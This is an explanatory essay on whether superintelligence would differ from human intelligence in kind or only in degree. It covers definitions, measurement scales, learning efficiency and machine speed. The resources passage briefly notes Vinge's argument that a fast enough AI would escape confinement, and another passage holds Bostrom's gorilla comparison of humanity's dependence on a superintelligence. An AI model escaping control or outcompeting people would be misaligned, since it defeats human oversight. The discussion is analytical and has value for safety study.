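# Is superintelligence a difference in kind or a higher score? Speed, generality and resources

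## What is meant by superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence (AI), although some definitions leave open whether the system runs on computers, living tissue or a mixture of the two. Writers disagree about whether such a system would differ from people in kind or would only do better at what people already do. The disagreement is partly about machines, but it also arises because definitions compare the machine with different things, from a single clever person to an organisation of experts.

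### From Good to Bostrom

The best-known early definition comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" now refers to any rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving the next AI.

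Good's definition does not specify how the machine would surpass people. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does, but he doubted that this would be enough, because the brain does so much at once. He estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He allowed that he might be wrong, since a brain may use much of its capacity to make up for unreliable neurons, which a machine with reliable parts would not need to do. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to produce people by ordinary reproduction. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that double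 the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for this, and the guess makes sense only if human ability is an ordinary point on a scale, with no barrier just above it.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be "more than cranking up the clock speed". He supported the distinction by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and conceded that nobody can say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. Much of the speculation he had read seemed to him to rest on the weak form, but he thought better guesses would come from considering the strong one.

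The philosopher Nick Bostrom at first defined superintelligence in a way that excluded groups such as companies and the scientific community. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wisdom and social skills. Groups can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than one brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, includes groups and describes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises.

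A **speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his estimate that an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is reasonable, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of work at biological speed. At a million times biological speed, an emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

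A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any human or human group. *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, gives Bostrom's standard as performance that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Such a system does best on work that can be split into parts, but it loses some of its advantage because its minds have to communicate with each other.

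A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, also includes Bostrom's condition that it be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it.

The reading-group guide compares the three forms of superintelligence to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. It suggests that the collective form is probably mostly a means to the other two. The boundaries between the forms are also less firm than their names suggest because, according to Bostrom, each form could eventually create the others. He therefore says that they share an indirect reach, though they differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands. For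 example, a fast human-like mind could design a better mind and hand the problem over to it, but only if human-like thinking is good enough to find the design and slow experiments do not hold up the work.

### A definition from 2026

More recently, the standard of comparison has grown from a person to an organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as intelligent as one human, meaning at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which must also outperform large groups of experts.

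They illustrate this with an imaginary contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms them in perhaps a tenth of the time, or less. The tools are limited to those of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit, the standard would keep changing, and in the extreme case the experts could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

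Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour, and the machine has to do better than that within about a year. The definition therefore requires both quality and speed, but it tests only output. Many copies working together might pass, as might a mind of some new design or a single human-like mind running 100,000 times faster, provided that one mind could do the whole job in sequence. Genewein and colleagues accept this breadth and note that one ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

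Their definition excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Each is superhuman in a single domain but lacks generality, the range of tasks on which a system performs well. Genewein and colleagues call the general-purpose models of 2026 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They expect the first AGI to be far above the median human on many tasks by the time it reaches the median on the rest. A system that performed at expert level on every task, and no higher, would fall between their two levels.

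They also considered a stricter test, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it may be much harder to meet and partly because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

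Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide. This theoretical measure averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. It treats intelligence as a continuum that includes both AGI and ASI, and they see no need to mark exactly where one ends and the other begins. Yet they also want ASI to be a "clear step change" above today's median person. Whether such a change can be a difference in kind, when both levels lie on the same continuum, depends on what one means by that term.

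### Three senses of "different in kind"

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined "difference in kind" to argue that humans are unlike all other animals. In *Intellect*, Adler (2020) says that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" if an underlying difference in degree explains it, and "radical" if none does. Ice, water and steam differ superficially in kind, since people can walk on ice and swim in water, but differences of degree in the motion of the molecules fully explain this.

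Judith Economos, a critic of Adler at the RAND Corporation, described superficial differences in kind in terms of a threshold in *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968). Two things differ in this way if they lie on opposite sides of a critical value of some graded property, such as molecular motion, and this explains why only one of them has a further, all-or-nothing property. She also warned that difference in kind is a weaker notion than it sounds. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and unless we restrict which properties count, every object differs radically from every other just by being itself. Adler admitted that he could not think of a radical difference in nature below the human level that no one could trace back to a difference in degree.

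When people call superintelligence different in kind, they may mean that it would perform a type of mental operation that human minds do not perform at all. Adler believed that humans differ from other animals in this way, because humans form concepts and animals do not. Bostrom (1998) raised a difficulty for any such claim in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, a message to an internet mailing list. If a superintelligence is a computable process, then people could in principle work through its program by hand, and so could do everything it does "given enough time and resources". This is sound, but a person could carry out the steps without understanding the process as a whole, so the argument does not show that human thought already contains the same operations.

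The time needed is also absurd. Bostrom's other 1998 paper roughly estimates the brain's capacity at around 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second along every connection and about 5 bits per signal. Someone performing one operation a second would take more than three billion years to reproduce one second of activity in a machine of that capacity. Eight billion people dividing the work perfectly would take nearly five months.

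So the phrase can have a more modest sense, in which the system gets results that humans cannot reach in practice. Bostrom's quality superintelligence uses this sense. By 1998 he had written that "qualitatively superior" might be the least misleading description, even though humans could in principle do the same things. He gave the example of a gifted child from ancient Rome, who lacks only modern knowledge and conceptual tools and could do what people today do if she were brought up now. Schooling could not bring a person of today level with a superintelligence, because that person would also lack the processing power. In Adler's vocabulary this difference might well be superficial, the effect of crossing a threshold, but a superficial difference can still matter in practice, as the difference between water and steam does.

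The phrase can also describe who can compete with whom. Bostrom's book compares humanity's position under a superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Vinge denied that a machine of the sort Good described would be humanity's tool, since people are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Such claims are about a relation between two parties, and they can be true even if the machine does nothing but ordinary thinking. Enough of that thinking, done fast enough, might drive out human competitors. Conversely, a mind with a wholly new mental operation but only one slow computer and no money might be unable to compete with anyone.

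### Compute, effective compute and the two disputes

AI researchers use the word "compute" for the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system, measured in operations like those in the brain estimate. Estimates of how much compute a human-level mind needs are rough. Bostrom also cited a figure by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from what is known about the retina and arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about a thousandth of Bostrom's own figure. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

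Raw compute understates progress because researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less of it. Effective compute corrects for this. If a better algorithm reaches the same score with a third of the computation, a data centre can do what previously took one three times its size. Genewein and colleagues multiply the compute a dollar buys, the dollars spent and the efficiency of the algorithms, and estimate that the product grows about tenfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency is measured against a fixed target, such as the score that the image-recognition program AlexNet reached in 2012. It therefore shows how much less compute a known result needs, and a large rise in effective compute is not in itself evidence that a new kind of result is coming.

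Whether superintelligence differs from human intelligence in kind or only in degree depends on whether any important intellectual task would stay closed to human-like thinking, however fast it ran and however many copies worked on it. If no task would, higher "quality" only means reaching the same results sooner. Vinge suspected that many tasks would stay closed. Bostrom leaned the same way in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name. He wrote that a machine's better architecture and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, "may be even more important" than its processing power and memory. In 1998, however, he had written that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

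The other dispute is about resources, and it too goes back to Good. He thought that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a person, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", meaning a thousandth of the £100 billion that one estimate gave as the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world. At the exchange rate of the time, the simulation would have cost about 350 times that amount. A finished system can face a similar shortfall, called its resource gap, which is the difference between the compute, energy, money and physical means it would need for superhuman results and those it can get. Vinge was more concerned with confinement, which means keeping a system cut off from the outside world except through limited channels, and he argued that a fast enough mind would find a way out. How much an escape would matter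 depends on the resources the system could get afterwards. If its abilities depend on a data centre's chips and electricity, a system that escapes without them may lose most of its superhuman ability.

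## Why might a higher test score fail to describe it?

If superintelligence is only more of what people already have, there should be a scale that includes people and continues well above them. Most scales in common use either stop at a maximum or lose their meaning not far above the best human results.

### Scales that run out

AI researchers often report a result as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right. Near the top of this scale, a small gain in score can mean a large drop in errors. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9 points but makes a tenth as many errors. If errors occur independently, its chance of getting every step right in a hundred-step job rises from about 37% to about 90%. If two systems both score 100%, the test cannot show whether one of them could do much harder work.

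IQ has no fixed maximum, but it is a person's rank within a human population, converted into a number. Test publishers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. By that convention, about one person in 740 scores 145 or more, and one in a billion scores 190 or more. The top score among eight billion people would be about 195. A score of 250 would be the top score among roughly 10<sup>23</sup> people, and no such population exists.

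Bostrom's book, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, gives a more extreme example. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have "no idea of what such an AI could actually do". It might be a bundle of programs that are superb at typical IQ questions and little else. In people, skill at these puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this is at best a correlation within one species. A language model that beats the average person on an IQ test need not have the abilities that usually accompany such a score.

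### The same progress on different scales

Games offer scales with no upper limit. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses these ratings to show how much depends on the choice of units. He explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. In this statistical model of contests, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual Elo scale, each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

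Ignoring draws, a program with an Elo rating of 2,400 has odds of 10 to 1 against an opponent who stays at 2,000, and wins about 91% of the games. At 2,800 the odds are 100 to 1 and the program wins 99%, and at 3,200 they are 1,000 to 1 and it wins 99.9%. If the program gains 50 points every year, the same results look different on each measure. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years, and the percentage of games it wins climbs and then flattens out just below 100.

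Ord notes that some papers call progress in computer chess merely linear, when they could equally have called it exponential. He thinks the problem is general. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign them, and there is often no agreement on which choice is natural. This makes the shape of a progress curve weak evidence about differences in kind. A sudden upward bend may disappear when the units change, and a flat stretch may hide a large change. But the order of the players is the same in all three charts.

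Reliability is a more striking example, because one measure of it can go to infinity while another reaches 100%. Engineers often measure how long a machine runs, on average, before it fails. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at random, on average once every ten hours of work. It will then finish about 90% of one-hour tasks without a mistake. If the average rises to a hundred hours, it will finish 99%, and at a thousand hours 99.9%. The average time between mistakes can keep growing without limit, while the percentage approaches 100. If that time became infinite on a certain date, the system would have become perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

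Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates removes that infinity but not the one at the centre. Ord argues that an infinite value on an intelligence scale may likewise come from the choice of scale.

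Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Ord regards it as somewhat like a time between failures. The longest tasks take a person only 16 hours, and METR says that the current version cannot estimate horizons beyond that. But even with an endless supply of longer tasks, an infinite horizon would only mean that the system could do the kind of work in the benchmark at any length without failing. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work, none of which the benchmark tests. Another system might solve much harder computer problems with much less compute.

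Ord has a similar doubt about effective compute. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. On tasks with no clean way to rate an answer, performance might level off no matter how much compute the system had.

### One scale for every possible agent

The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that does not depend on a human population or on a particular set of questions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins it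 is best always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form. They then define the intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbol π stands for the agent, meaning the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its score. The symbol μ stands for one environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every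 extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The sign Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over all environments.

Environments with simple rules carry most of the weight, which favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average.

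Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this scale because chess is a complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns next to nothing anywhere else. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in many environments. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where people belong on the scale. Humans should do well in the simplest environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling the senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

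If this measure is the right one, a superintelligence is a system with a higher score, and Genewein and colleagues treat it that way when they put AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuum. But two systems on a continuous scale can still have what Adler called a superficial difference in kind. One of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward whenever the agent does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic program cannot learn this rule, because its table does not connect one action with the one before. A version that remembers one step further back can learn it completely. Its total score rises only slightly, even though it can now do a task that the basic program could not.

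Nobody can calculate this measure, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that a continuous score would show gradual progress better than a pass-or-fail test such as Turing's, but that researchers cannot apply this one directly to real agents. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a random sample of environments. They also argue that a definition does not have to be a practical test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes certain tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Similarly, Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 could excel at an intelligence test without being generally intelligent.

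More fundamentally, the score depends on how the tasks are weighted. The weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each task, which varies with the programming language, or more exactly with the "reference machine" that runs the program. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without restrictions on the machine, the choice can determine which agents score well. For any computable agent, they can choose weights so that the heaviest environment gives zero reward forever after any departure from that agent's behaviour. The chosen agent, however stupid, can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while an AIXI designed for other weights scores close to the minimum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence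 is "entirely subjective". Someone therefore has to decide how much each task counts, though the weights in the proof are contrived and ordinary choices may not rank agents absurdly.

Ordinary weights also leave complex tasks with almost no effect on the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The tasks on which a superintelligence would leave people behind are presumably complex. Success at a task of 1,000 bits adds at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. A machine could therefore go from human-level science to something far beyond it with almost no change in its score.

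Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the related complaint that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. The measure could instead count only tasks of present or future human interest, but that would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and people would again have to choose the tasks.

### Skill or the efficiency of learning

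All the scales so far measure how well a system performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is only the product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Measuring that efficiency means accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn and how far those tasks differ from what it has already met. Suppose two students start with the same knowledge and get the same mark in an exam, one after ten practice papers and the other after a thousand. By Chollet's definition the first student is more intelligent, but their marks don't show the difference.

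Legg and Hutter had already rejected definitions that take resources into account. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their own measure still favours agents that learn quickly from experience, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning, so they disagree with Chollet only in part. But their measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. Ord describes Chollet's measure as capability per unit of input, where the inputs could include training data, built-in knowledge and the compute used in training or in answering. Ord adds that people who agreed to measure intelligence this way would still have to agree on how to weight the different kinds of capability. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by Yuri Gurevich, doubts that the everyday idea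 of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

Efficiency also has a ceiling, because no system can learn more from its experience than the experience contains. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a more recent post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" and compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. According to Towell, Chollet believes humans are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell replies that human learning is efficient mainly on the sorts of problem our ancestors faced, and that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let us think about them all at once.

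Even if Chollet is right about the ceiling, that ceiling limits only how efficiently a machine can learn. A machine that learned inefficiently from enormous amounts of data could still outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, which would make it a superintelligence by the usual definition. People competing with it would care about its skill, not how many examples it had needed.

### One dimension or many

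The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to place intelligence on a scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many new sorts of mind, better described as "extra-human" than as superhuman.

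Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of this view. They accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees, but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices. A model of intelligence could list every type of task, give each type a weight and combine the results with a formula. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different figure. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. If so, neither an absurd mistake nor a brilliant result on one type of task would show whether a system has great general intelligence.

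These arguments work well against ranking a squirrel and a calculator, since each beats the other at something, but they are weaker against superintelligence. A system that did better than every human at every task would rank first under any set of weights, so we could call it superior without reducing intelligence to a single dimension. The usual definition of superintelligence comes close to this, since it requires superiority at nearly all intellectual tasks. The weights would still affect how far ahead the system was, and a large enough weight on the few exceptions could reverse the order, but that would be a strange way to weigh them. MIRI makes a similar point about Bostrom, who used a single line for intelligence only as a simplification and wrote that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead.

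Kelly's argument therefore depends on his further claim that no single system could be ahead on everything. He bases it on an engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose device always does worse than specialised ones. He notes that machines as a group can outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The comparison is imperfect, because physical parts interfere with each other more than programs do. With enough memory and processing power, one computer can hold a chess program, a calculator and a translator without making any of them worse. A system of fixed size does face trade-offs, but they do not rule out a larger one that surpasses us at everything.

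Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above us, and suggests that humans might already be at the maximum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, takes the opposite view. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, he describes a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He puts the last two close together because their brains have the same parts and, at most, minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee could not tell which of them was cleverer. When he showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

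The two were probably measuring different things. Yudkowsky's distances are differences in brain design, and a small difference in design can have a large effect on what someone achieves, as it did between Einstein and the village idiot in physics. Without agreed units, neither diagram can be simply correct. A chess program's progress can likewise be linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Yudkowsky filled the right end of his line with beings from science fiction, and he admitted that this was the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. His better argument was that the human brain has obvious weaknesses. It has trillions of synapses but needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This supports the view that minds can be more capable than ours, but not any particular estimate of how much more.

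### Extending the g factor beyond humans

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, or general intelligence. It accounts for much of the variation between people on almost every intelligence test. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts *g* but rejects the idea of superintelligence. In a debate about large AI models, he called "general intelligence" in the AI sense a meaningless concept. Sarah Constantin, a guest writer on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, asked how he could hold both views, and why *g*, if it measures something real, should not make sense somewhat above the highest human level.

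In a reply that Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker argued that *g* describes differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy, and explains almost nothing about how thinking works. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may on average be better fencers and shooters, but that does not explain how bodies work or how to build a "superathlete". He added that if superintelligence meant a sky-high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

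He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but they use different technologies rather than a single "superpower." Similarly, he argued, AI successes come from engineering aimed at particular problems.

Pinker is persuasive about *g* itself. The factor exists because abilities go together in people, and they need not go together in machines. But Aaronson's case does not depend on *g*. He proposed that we would recognise a superintelligence if it surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He saw no physical reason why this would be impossible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited supply of energy restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution did not shape it for subjects like algebraic number theory.

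Aaronson answered the Superman comparison by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one "superpower" should make all of these possible, yet general-purpose computers do them all. Pinker separately objected to Aaronson's first reply, arguing that imagination is a poor guide to engineering. His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but never arrived. He added that even driving a car had proved much harder than he would have predicted, and that surpassing people at "everything" would multiply such difficulties. Aaronson thought this was mostly an argument about how long it would take.

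The computer example shows that one mechanism can underlie abilities that seem unrelated, but not that intelligence is such a mechanism. Aaronson's test compares two distances without providing a unit for either, and nobody knows how many points separated von Neumann from an average person. We can name mathematics that he produced and most people could not. A claim that some machine is equally far above him would need examples of work that it produced and he could not.

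## Would a human-level mind running much faster be different in kind?

The simplest superintelligence to describe is a mind that is no better than a human one but runs much faster. Each of its thoughts could occur to some person, so only its speed could make it different in kind from people.

### From the speed of neurons to the speed of thought

The argument that a human-level mind could run much faster starts with hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals as light, at 300 million metres a second. These figures come from AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book. The machine is ten million times faster by the first comparison and 2.5 million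 times faster by the second.

Human thinking consists of neurons signalling to one another. Bostrom points out that anything a brain does in under a second, such as recognising a face, takes not much more than a hundred of these steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain manages this because billions of neurons work at once. A processor gets through a hundred cycles in 50 billionths of a second. If faster parts passed on the same signals in the same pattern, the same thoughts would take less time.

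However, one processor cycle does much less than a neuron does when it fires, so the ratio of ten million overstates how much faster a machine could think. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that a circuit needs a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Even then, it estimates, human-style thinking could run 10,000 times faster than ours. The estimate covers passing on a spike but not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, for which scientists have no agreed figure.

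It also assumes special circuits with enough transistors to represent every neuron at once. An ordinary computer has far fewer processing units than a brain has neurons, so each unit has to simulate many neurons in turn. If Bostrom's rough figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for the brain is right, a computer with exactly that capacity would think at human speed, whatever its clock speed. A millionfold speed-up would take 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second.

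One small piece of thinking can take many processor cycles, as today's language models show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes about 45 to 49 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A processor running at two billion cycles a second goes through more than 40 million cycles in the time the model takes to write one token.

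### A year in 32 seconds

Suppose that someone nevertheless built a mind that ran a million times faster than ours. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this mind would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. A forty-year career would take it 21 minutes. If its owner gave it a problem and came back an hour later, it would have had more than a century to think.

The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. A three-second question would seem to last 35 days, and a robot arm's one-second swing nearly 12 days. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the mind might cope partly by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that the number of processor cycles between a command and the response grows with the size of whatever has to move, so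 small, nearby tools would suit a fast mind best.

A human-like mind might not withstand the isolation. Vinge guessed that a sped-up human-equivalent mind would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, two weeks would be 38,000 years for the mind. Its owners could restart it from an earlier copy, but anything it had worked out since then would be lost unless it had written it down.

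### Thinking faster and thinking more

A data centre could instead run a thousand copies of a mind at ordinary speed. In an hour they would do as much thinking as one mind running a thousand times faster, but they might make less progress. Sandberg illustrates the difference with arithmetic. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to add up 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity is harder to divide among processors, because they need this year's positions before they can calculate next year's.

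A job's critical path is its longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Adding copies of a mind cannot make the job shorter than its critical path, but a faster mind gets through the path sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide therefore suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as quickly. A group might still have an advantage because it combines different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

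Genewein and colleagues note that more compute can allow either deeper sequential calculation or more calculation in parallel. In practice, extra chips add parallel work much more easily. A provider can spread one copy's calculations over more chips, but the chips then have to keep exchanging results, and each step still has to wait for the one before. AI companies' products reflect this. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this mode runs up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, and the company's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model with the same quality. In the company's own tests, Fable 5.2 also coordinated hundreds of subagents (other AI agents to which it hands parts of a job), and sometimes more than a thousand. A customer can thus buy two or three times the serial speed, or something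 like a thousand times as much parallel work.

### How fast current models work

No current model writes or works at close to a million times human speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* measures that model's output at about 62 tokens a second. If a token averages three-quarters of an English word, Claude Fable 5.1 writes roughly 2,800 words a minute and GPT-6 Astra roughly 2,000. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the models write about 13 to 19 times as fast as people speak. Their lead in reading is greater, since they can take in several books within seconds.

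A model that writes faster can still finish later if it writes more, and models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall score on its Intelligence Index. According to the company's pages on the two models, Fable used 110 million tokens for the whole index, while Astra used 54 million at its highest effort setting. Fable writes faster, but at these rates it would take about one and a half times as long to complete the index.

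The index now combines nine tests of coding, science and office work. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, takes 0.6 minutes, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 took about 26 to 36 minutes on longer office assignments at its top three settings. On tasks that involve operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes each, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

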